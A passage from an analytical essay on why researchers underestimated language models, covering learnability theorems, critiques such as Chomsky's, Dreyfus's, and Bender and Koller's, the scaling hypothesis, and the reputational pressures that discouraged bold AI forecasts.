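### Gold's theorem on learning a language

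E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) gave a different reason to doubt that a machine could learn from text. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner receives correct sentences one at a time, in any order, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its answer afterward. Gold proved that no method can succeed for every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

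The proof uses a hostile teacher and languages whose sentences are all strings of the letter *a*. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner names the language whose only sentence is "a", which the learner must eventually do because that may be the right answer. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner names the language of those two, then adds "aaa", and so on for ever. The learner keeps changing its answer, so it never identifies the infinite language of all strings of *a*, even though the teacher presents every sentence in it. A learner that settles on the infinite language early fails whenever the right answer is one of the finite ones.

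Some linguists and psychologists took this as support for Noam Chomsky's view that children, whom adults rarely correct, must be born with strong limits on the grammars they consider. It also seemed to imply that a program couldn't learn grammar from a large amount of text. But Gold required a learner to identify every language in the collection exactly, whatever the order of the sentences. He suggested several ways around the result himself, including that the possible human languages may form a much smaller collection.

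In 1969 James Horning dropped the assumption of a hostile teacher. He assumed instead that sentences arrive at random, each with a fixed probability, and proved that a learner can then identify grammars of a common probabilistic type from correct sentences alone. Under this assumption, the absence of a construction is evidence that the language doesn't allow it. If a construction makes up one sentence in a thousand, the chance of not meeting it in 10,000 sentences is about 1 in 22,000.

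Gold's learner had to settle on a single grammar, but a language model only assigns probabilities to the next token. GPT-3 learned to write grammatical English by training on text, without anyone marking sentences as wrong. It needed far more text than any child hears, so this leaves open how children learn. But Horning's result was fifty years old by then, and throughout that time Gold's theorem had not been a good reason to expect such training to fail.

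### Arguments against any learning machine

In his no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. For each rule that fits the examples and predicts yes for the next case, another rule fits them equally well and predicts no. Some people took this to mean that a general-purpose learner is impossible. However, almost all of the problems in that average have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorems also apply to human brains. A learner can be very general in practice if it favours the kinds of pattern that are common in the world.

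Another argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statement about numbers can't be proved from those axioms. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human minds can do something no computer can. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allowed that thinking might be a kind of computation that ordinary computers can't perform.

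The argument is weak because it depends on the axioms being consistent. The mathematician knows that the statement is true only if she knows that the axioms don't contradict one another, and she has no way to see that for a very complicated program. People also contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem may not apply to them. It also doesn't apply to a language model, which can guess and make mistakes. Machines that prove new theorems don't refute Penrose's account of understanding, but they show that Gödel's theorem was no guide to how much mathematics a computer could do.

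The oldest objection comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Every computer does follow its program, but the programmer doesn't have to know how to do the task. In machine learning, the program describes how to adjust a model's weights and contains no rules for recognising frogs or forming grammatical sentences. Arthur Samuel demonstrated this in the 1950s with a draughts program that improved with practice until it played better than he did.

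### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

The newest argument, from intractability, came after ChatGPT. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the resources needed grow impossibly fast as situations become more complex. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program equal to it could exist, but they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic time. They call the AI systems that companies can build in the next few decades "at best decoys".

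The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that does at least slightly better than chance at choosing behaviour a person might show, and her learning method only has to succeed some of the time. The argument is that if even this task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

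The proof uses a problem that other theorists had already shown to be intractable. A source produces pairs of inputs and answers. Either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, one could feed it the pairs and check whether the program it returned beat chance. This would solve the intractable problem quickly, so her method can't exist.

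Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it pairs from any source, including one that scrambles its answers with a code. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that is excellent at learning from people but useless on coded data. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn from every source, which computer scientists had known for decades.

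He makes the point with a parody that replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". Every step still holds, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although computers have done it since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Dr. Ingenia's task was also no easier than the real one, despite its ideal conditions. She had perfect data and a free choice of method, but the proof required her to handle sources of data unlike any human being. A network designed for images learns from photographs more easily than a blind search would, because its structure already suits them. Ruling out a similar advantage for human behaviour would require a precise mathematical description of how people behave, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof doesn't settle whether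 human-level AI is possible. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

Existing language models also provide evidence, if a passage of text is treated as a situation and the writer's next token as the behaviour. GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18%, whereas a random choice from its vocabulary would be right once in 50,000 times. Human writing is therefore clearly unlike the coded data on which van Rooij and colleagues' proof depends. No finite result can contradict their theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, and they say that present performance will not scale up.

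Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and they attribute much of the rise in benchmark scores to leaked test questions, badly built tests and developers aiming at the score. Even if they are right about the models, it doesn't follow that a machine has to model people so exactly to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

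### How far the theorems caused the doubts

In 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who led the group at Bell Labs where both worked, made two bets with a dinner at stake. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks worked well on large collections of data. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still be using networks like those of 1995. Jackel lost his bet because no such theory had arrived by 2000, and Vapnik lost his because people went on using the networks without one.

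The fear of local minima was also common enough for Yann LeCun to give a talk in 2007 called *Who Is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?* (a non-convex loss may have more than one local minimum). Gold's theorem mostly influenced people who study language and the mind. In 2004 the philosopher Kent Johnson wrote an article about how cognitive scientists had misread it.

In 2016, four years after the ImageNet result, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge with a background in Bayesian statistics, published a blog post called *Deep Learning Is Easy – Learn Something Harder*. In *We May Be Surprised Again* (2023), he admitted that he had underestimated how much simple techniques would achieve and had probably given counterproductive advice. He recalled that many academics around him had been sceptical too. By then he took language models seriously, because clever reasons for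 expecting a method to fail had already misled people like him once. This is only one case, but the 2016 post can still be checked. In it, he told students that deep learning was too easy to be worth much of their time, rather than using a theorem to predict that it would fail. This suggests that a taste for difficult mathematics did as much harm as any particular result.

Other people gave up on neural networks because they had seen them perform badly, as Norvig had in about 1981 and as many researchers later did with LeCun's. Support vector machines had elegant mathematics behind them, but they also won competitions. Where researchers had both poor results and discouraging theorems to consider, it is hard to say which persuaded them. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that the theorems did not by themselves cause the AI winters, which also had to do with money, hardware and the habits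 of researchers. One formal argument did reach people who controlled budgets when, in 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that AI suffered from "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. But that was mainly a criticism of symbolic AI.

The theorems may well have discouraged work on neural networks between 1969 and 2012, but they explain later forecasting errors less well. By the end of 2016, the ImageNet result and the random-label experiment had given anyone who followed the field strong reasons to distrust the classical warnings. The superforecasters who expected 13% on the MATH benchmark in 2021 were extrapolating from earlier scores rather than reasoning from a theorem. When Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models, he found that a surprising number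 rested on the claim that the models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Most of the people who made this claim offered no proof, and nobody yet knows how to prove it.

The theorists' results still stand. A single-layer perceptron still can't compute exclusive or, and the 1969 theorem correctly showed that researchers needed hidden layers. Worrying about overfitting was sensible when a data set held a few thousand examples, and it still is for anyone with so few. Researchers who had seen a method fail, and knew of no guarantee that it would ever succeed, were right to prefer one that worked and had a guarantee.

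The defence doesn't cover everything that theorists wrote, because some of them overstated their results, as careless readers did. Minsky and Papert went beyond their theorems when they added the word "sterile", and van Rooij and colleagues made a claim in their abstract that their proof doesn't support. Optimists can make the same mistake. Universal approximation theorems, which date from about 1989, show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and Landgrebe and Smith report that people now cite them as a reason to expect general AI. But the theorems establish only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or how much data and compute that would take.

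## Assumptions about language, understanding and mind

Many people doubted language models because of their views about language or thought, rather than a theorem. These views implied that learning to predict text could never lead to general ability. Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists had argued for such views since the 1950s, mostly to criticize something other than language models.

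Some of these arguments concern whether a machine understands anything, and others concern what it can do. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, separates the two questions. A man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so well that people outside the room take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would understand none either. Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. But Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect, so accepting his argument gave no reason to expect a machine to fail at translation or programming. Predicting failure requires the further premise that a system without understanding will eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding.

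### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in a 1965 report for RAND and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers then assumed that intelligent behaviour comes from following rules, whether or not people are aware of them. Dreyfus replied that a skilled driver or chess player mostly responds to the situation as a whole. A rule meant to capture the skill, such as "brake when a child is near the road", has exceptions. Deciding when they apply takes another rule, which has exceptions too. In Dreyfus's view, people escape this regress through practical know-how, which they have because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people. A program made of explicit rules lacks this know-how, so he expected such programs to cope only in small, artificial worlds.

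Dreyfus's argument was a good forecast for symbolic AI. The rule-based expert systems of the 1980s were expensive to maintain and failed outside their specialities. His views on chess held up less well. He mocked the chess programs of 1965 and lost to one in 1967, though he maintained that he had only been describing the programs that existed at the time.

Nobody writes the rules for a neural network, so the argument doesn't apply to one. Dreyfus saw this, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart complained that supporters of symbolic AI had pushed neural networks aside too early. The brothers still doubted that a network would generalise as people do. A network can generalise from any set of examples in countless ways, and they thought it might need a structure like the brain's, and human needs and emotions, to choose the ways that people find sensible. Language models have none of those needs,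 but they have learned a good deal about what people find sensible from what people write. The slow progress of household robots fits the brothers' view better.

### What children never hear

Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts with how English speakers form questions. "The man is hungry" becomes "Is the man hungry?", so a child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. Applied to "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner", that rule gives "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?", which is wrong. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the structure of the sentence. Chomsky then argued:

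- Simple questions fit both rules, and the longer ones that would distinguish them are so rare that a person might go through much of life without hearing one.
- Children nevertheless learn the structural rule, and hardly ever make the mistake that the other rule would produce.
- What they hear cannot explain this, so they must be born with a bias towards structural rules.

The conclusion is about children, who hear rather little language. It implies nothing about a machine that reads thousands of times as much, although many people took it, like Gold's theorem, as a reason to expect such a machine to fail.

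In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He wrote that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English because neither had ever occurred in it, though every speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. This assumes that a model can only count sequences it has already seen. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira built a simple model that sorted words into classes, and it gave the first version about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

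In March 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this the following year by training small language models on English and on versions of it scrambled according to rules no human language uses. The models learned ordinary English more easily.

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, went further and argued that language models refute Chomsky's whole approach, because they learn grammar without anyone building it into them. Among the linguists who replied, Roni Katzir pointed to constructions that speakers handle easily and the models got wrong, and he denied that an engineering product is a theory of the human mind. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz objected that the models were trained on far more language than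 any child hears. Researchers in a competition called BabyLM have since trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. The best entries do well on tests of grammar, but they do not learn as children do, from speech and with other people. The dispute about how children learn language therefore continues, but hardly anyone still doubts that a machine can learn English grammar from enough text.

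### Thoughts that come in pairs

In 1988, after backpropagation had revived interest in neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were the wrong model of the mind. They began with the claim that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system guarantees this because it builds both thoughts from the same parts with the same rule. In a network as Fodor and Pylyshyn described it, a thought is a pattern of activity that has no such parts. Training could therefore produce one thought without the other, which would leave unexplained why people who can think one can always think the other. They said that a network designed to guarantee systematicity would merely be a symbolic system running on different machinery.

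They were explaining how human thought is organised, not forecasting what networks would achieve, and the last step of their argument allows that a network could do anything a symbolic program can. But a reader could easily take the argument as a prediction that networks would fail with new combinations of familiar words, and for thirty years that prediction seemed correct. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out simple commands. The networks learned "walk", "walk twice" and many similar phrases, but learned "jump" only by itself. When tested on new commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", they succeeded about 1% of the time.

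By 2023 the same two researchers had trained a network that matched people on problems of this kind, by giving it many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Large language models routinely combine familiar words in new ways, but they still show lapses of the sort that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

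### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the most direct case against language models. It asks readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself, and he manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

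The argument behind the story runs as follows:

- The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker wants to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only the expressions themselves, which Bender and Koller call form.
- Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the relation.
- A system trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

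Many specialists doubted that a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, only 51% accepted that such a model could ever do so in some non-trivial sense. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) treats the conclusion that text is not enough as true by definition, because the definition of meaning already requires something that text lacks. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof of this conclusion "straightforward and convincing" under some common definitions of meaning, but not others.

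Bender and Koller's argument was about understanding, but they also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it could not connect its words to the world. They gave GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear. One of its suggestions was "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that this addition problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

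That forecast was already wrong when the paper was presented in July 2020. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 about five weeks earlier. Like GPT-2, it had learned only by predicting text. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time.

Bender and Koller considered whether the octopus could keep up the deception if he read enough, and answered that he would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. This overlooks the possibility that he could learn a procedure for producing replies. There are 10,000 possible additions of two whole numbers below 100 and a million of two below 1,000, but one method of carrying digits covers them all. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what would happen if the octopus had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for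 twenty years. He would have read a great deal about bears and sticks. He might still be unable to recognise a bear, and the paper grants that a language model cannot by itself act in the world, but A needed only advice on fending off the bear.

Bender and Koller imagined a stricter test, in which a model trained on all the code on the website GitHub written in the programming language Java is asked to work out what a program does when it runs. They thought this impossible because code does not contain its own results, though they granted that some of it includes tests listing the expected output. In March 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program that calculates the 83rd Fibonacci number (each number in the series is the sum of the two before it). According to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, the model worked out the right answer. It answered wrongly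 when he asked for the 83rd number without the program, so it probably hadn't memorised the answer. Other researchers confirmed the ability but found that it broke down on longer calculations. GPT had also been trained on far more than code, including explanations of what programs do, so this was not quite the test Bender and Koller had described.

They also wrote that their claim did not apply to models trained further on tasks that carry information beyond form. Developers now train their models on people's judgements of the answers, and often on pictures too. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* concludes that the octopus argument justifies no strong prediction about such models. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, call the scepticism partly "prescient" because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Both readings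 are fair, but the argument was a poor basis for predicting what products since ChatGPT would do, because it exempts nearly all of them.

Cheng and Cotterell also offer a more exact version of the octopus argument. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words and C the context, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about meaning that remains when someone has only the words. It equals the uncertainty that would remain even with context, plus the uncertainty that context would remove. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out pronouns. If a sentence could equally well be about any of four people, nobody who has only the sentence can expect to pick the right one more than 25% of the time, and more training won't help. The result is sound, but it applies equally to a person who finds the sentence on a slip of paper. Context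 here includes the earlier conversation, which chatbot users supply as they type. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn from isolated words, and gives no reason to expect a machine to read worse than a person.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. The paper is mainly about harms, including energy use, prejudice in the training data and readers who trust fluent text too much. They also asked whether high test scores would teach anyone how to build a machine that understands, but they set no limit on how well a model might score. Someone could answer no to their question and still expect the scores to rise.

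Other critics did draw conclusions about performance. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces an exchange in which the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3, "Is it safe to walk downstairs backwards if I close my eyes?" The first answer was that there was nothing to worry about. He asked three more times and got three contradictory answers. Smith's explanation was that such algorithms "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean." He may be right, but later models, which still learned mostly from text, answered such questions much more reliably. If not knowing what words mean were the whole explanation for GPT-3's errors, that improvement should have required a new way for models to learn meaning.

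### From prediction to understanding

The opposing argument also starts from the fact that a language model only predicts text, but it draws the opposite conclusion. Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, using the falling number of bits per character that a model needs to correct its guesses:

- What people write depends on logic, on cause and effect, and on what they know about one another.
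- Training rewards a model for using anything that makes the next piece of text easier to predict.
- Once the model has learned the easy patterns, such as spelling, many of its remaining errors occur where only knowledge of the subject helps, as when it says that ice cream put in a freezer will melt.
- If the errors keep falling, the model must therefore come to represent what the text is about.

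The argument needs a measure of how well a reader who understands a text would predict it. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a passage letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. His subjects could use everything they knew about the language and the world. In 1996 a program that used only the statistics of short strings of letters reached 1.46 bits. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the difference of about 0.2 bits between the program's result and Shannon's upper estimate. Researchers had therefore published the central idea, though as a question, a year before the ImageNet result.

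Gwern called the argument that a model must learn to reason if it predicts text well enough "logically impeccable", but he had long doubted it because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know of several methods that would solve any problem on an impossibly large computer, and he thought text prediction could be another. He also thought a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or that abstraction might require a different kind of network. These were good objections, because the argument gives no reason to think a model will predict text that well. He changed his mind after seeing GPT-3's results.

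In 2020 Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error at predicting text was about twice a human reader's. But in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token, as the models do, and found them worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. That model was plainly less intelligent than the people, and probably did better because it had learned more of the names, phrases and habits of style that make up most of ordinary text. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the rare, difficult things. This weakens the argument that a model must understand text to predict it well, although the error may eventually fall so low that reaching it requires learning those things.

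Better evidence comes from looking inside the models. Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a small version of GPT on millions of games of Othello, written as lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to make legal moves almost without error. The team then trained a second, much smaller network that could recover the positions of the pieces from the first one's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that it represented a black piece as white, the model changed its moves to match. Scientific American quotes Li's explanation that working out the rules is the best way to compress so many games.

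The Othello model was trained only on form, in this case lists of moves, yet it built a usable representation of the board. Othello is an easy case, however, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas no amount of writing completely determines the world. Work on ordinary language gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Scientific American reports that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University found that language models had learned how red relates to maroon and crimson without seeing any colours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numbers text models use to represent words onto the numbers vision models use to represent pictures, accurately enough to find the right picture for a word. Researchers usually need some matched words and pictures to build such a map, so the octopus would still need someone to show it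 what a few words, such as "coconut", refer to.

### Changed minds and moved boundaries

Douglas Hofstadter's view of the mind led him to a forecast that he later gave up. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he wrote that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it also had general intelligence. When computers began to beat the best players, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In 2022 he and a colleague asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time in hours and minutes. Hofstadter took this as a sign that GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying.

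A year later he told a podcast interviewer that watching his core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come close to the human mind, and he now thought they might soon surpass it. He was especially surprised that a network in which signals pass in only one direction could do so much, since he had long believed that thought depends on loops. He kept some doubts, and that July he wrote in The Atlantic that GPT-4's attempt to imitate him was vague and nothing like his own writing.

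Others changed their views less, and Bender has kept hers. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Hofstadter's, told Scientific American that the models had "challenged my views", but she did not know whether they could do such things as generally as people can. Yoshua Bengio said they were "much more than a stochastic parrot", though he doubted that they represent the world quite as people do.

Hofstadter's remark about chess is also an example of the old habit of deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". Bender and Koller came close to this when they discussed programs that learn to translate without seeing any translated sentences. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict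 their conclusion, but one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

Such a change of mind can be reasonable, as Steve Newman argued about chess. But someone who has decided that chess needed no thought, and then that translation needed no understanding, should be less confident that the next task needs either. Most critics instead kept the premise that hard tasks require a mind and applied it to harder tasks.

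*The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes some of this failure of foresight to people dismissing AI as "just a bunch of multiplications". Gwern replies that any successful explanation of intelligence has to explain it in terms of parts that aren't intelligent. He quotes Moravec's account of Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue, in which Kasparov thought he had met an "alien intelligence" while the machine's builders saw only a fast search through possible moves. Moravec predicted that the engineers who knew advanced robots best "will be the last to admit they have real minds", and added that a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope either.

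His remark fits the researchers who dismissed language models as autocomplete, but several people who built the largest models were among the first to think the models might have something like a mind. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in February 2022 that the largest neural networks might already be "slightly conscious".

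## Reputation, caution and agreement among researchers

Other researchers publicly mocked Sutskever for suggesting that neural networks might be slightly conscious. Yann LeCun's reply began with "Nope". Nobody had a test that could settle the question, but raising it could make a famous researcher look silly. Some people think that fear of this kind of embarrassment explains much of the failure to foresee how fast AI would progress. They argue that researchers had learned that bold predictions, unlike timid ones, damage careers, and so spoke more cautiously in public than the evidence justified.

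### The price of a false alarm

AI researchers learned to be cautious during the AI winters, when funders and customers withdrew because the field had not kept its promises. After Lighthill's report, the British government cut its support for AI to a handful of universities. In the late 1980s companies lost interest in expert systems and in the specialised computers that ran them. The New York Times reported in 2005 that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Many called their work machine learning or informatics instead.

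A little arithmetic shows how far such a fear could distort public opinion. Suppose a researcher has to say whether some ability will arrive within ten years, and privately gives it a probability p. A false alarm would cost her F in reputation, and missing a real advance would cost her M. She protects her reputation best by predicting the advance only when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed advance would harm a researcher's reputation equally, she predicts the advance once she thinks it more likely than not. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm, she has to be 90% sure. If missing an advance would do no harm, she never predicts one. Researchers in a field could therefore all privately think an advance likely and still publicly agree that it wasn't coming.

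People who fail to foresee an advance can be ridiculed, as Dreyfus still is for losing to a chess program, but it is hard to think of a laboratory that lost its funding because its director was too cautious. A bold prediction can bring unwelcome publicity. At a meeting in Davos in 2015, Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, said off the record that superhuman AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Within hours, a British newspaper was warning its readers about "sociopathic" robots.

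### A subject with a bad name

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on in the 2000s, after Shane Legg suggested it to his former employer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as the title for a book of essays. Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When he and Demis Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010, he said, they met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences. Hassabis remembers similar reactions from academics. Goertzel, who has long complained that mainstream AI gave up on general intelligence in favour of narrow problems, set up a separate annual conference on AGI in 2008.

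Founders of successful companies may exaggerate how widely they were once ridiculed, and the stigma did not stop DeepMind from finding investors and hiring good researchers. Google reportedly bought the company for about £400 million in 2014.

The bad name came from the Singularity movement as well as the AI winters. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces much of the early discussion to this movement, whose members expected accelerating technology to transform humanity. Its best-known member, Ray Kurzweil, wrote that intelligence would eventually spread from Earth and saturate the universe. Critics accused him of preaching a religion, and some people who shared his expectations about AI stopped using his vocabulary. A researcher who avoided the word "AGI" in 2010 may have been worried about funding, or may not have wanted to be associated with the Singularity movement.

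Russell also accused some of his colleagues of denying that human-level AI was possible. In 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on AI published a report saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible", though its panel admitted ten years later that few people had seen the progress coming. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compared the report's claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that there would never be a cure for cancer. He thought that researchers had become defensive, and that after decades of insisting human-level AI was possible, some began to deny it when other people argued that it might be dangerous.

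### The reception of GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. He summed up the consensus with a blog post's title, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Half a year later the paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS. By Gwern's account, researchers were then scrambling to explain that they had predicted it all along, and by 2022 they were calling it boringly obvious that larger models do better.

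Gwern is a partisan source, and one post by nostalgebraist, a blogger with no position in the field to defend, doesn't establish a consensus. The people who gave the paper its award were researchers too, so the scorn was neither universal nor lasting. Gwern made a more specific claim in a December 2020 note to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that almost no researchers would say publicly which abilities a model with a trillion parameters would have or lack.

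In the same essay, under the heading "Authority without accountability", Gwern criticized eminent experts who had argued from 2014 to 2016 that the excitement about AI was excessive and might end in another AI winter. They were wrong, and he knew of few who had admitted it. In his description, such experts sound calm and respectable, give no numbers, consider only the ways a new idea could fail, and can't be asked what would change their minds. He concluded that researchers' public comments on the risks of AI were worthless as evidence, because they would have said the same things whether or not scaling worked.

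He doesn't name these experts in the passage or quote their forecasts, so the charge is hard to check. His own history also counts against it, because he was a writer outside the field, with no grants or professorship to lose, and he still doubted scaling for as long as many of the professors did.

### Smoke without an alarm

Three years before the GPT-3 essay, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no advance, however impressive, would make it respectable to say that AGI was close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even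 when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm people. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what the rest of a group thinks because everyone is hiding the same doubts.

Yudkowsky thought AI could have no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people can always argue that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Some prominent researchers had said that it would convince them that AGI was near if they could see how to build it with their current tools, or if their work stopped feeling difficult. But companies pay leading engineers to do difficult things, so their work will always feel difficult. Others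 were waiting for an AI that seemed intelligent in conversation, which Yudkowsky thought would happen only when AGI already existed.

Yudkowsky tested his suspicion at a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future had been "socially desirable verbal behavior" and was not based on a worked-out expectation.

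That may be too harsh. Hassabis was in the room, and as Yudkowsky says, the panellists knew he might have DeepMind do whatever they named. Both predictions seem to have held for their two years, though programs reached about 90% on Winograd schemas by the summer of 2019. Yudkowsky also cited the gap between the AI Impacts dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation, which was 77 years in the 2016 survey. Readers pointed out that the order of the questions could explain this gap. The people who forecast full automation of occupations had first given dates for several particular occupations and for one they expected to be especially late, so they would naturally put the last occupation of all later still.

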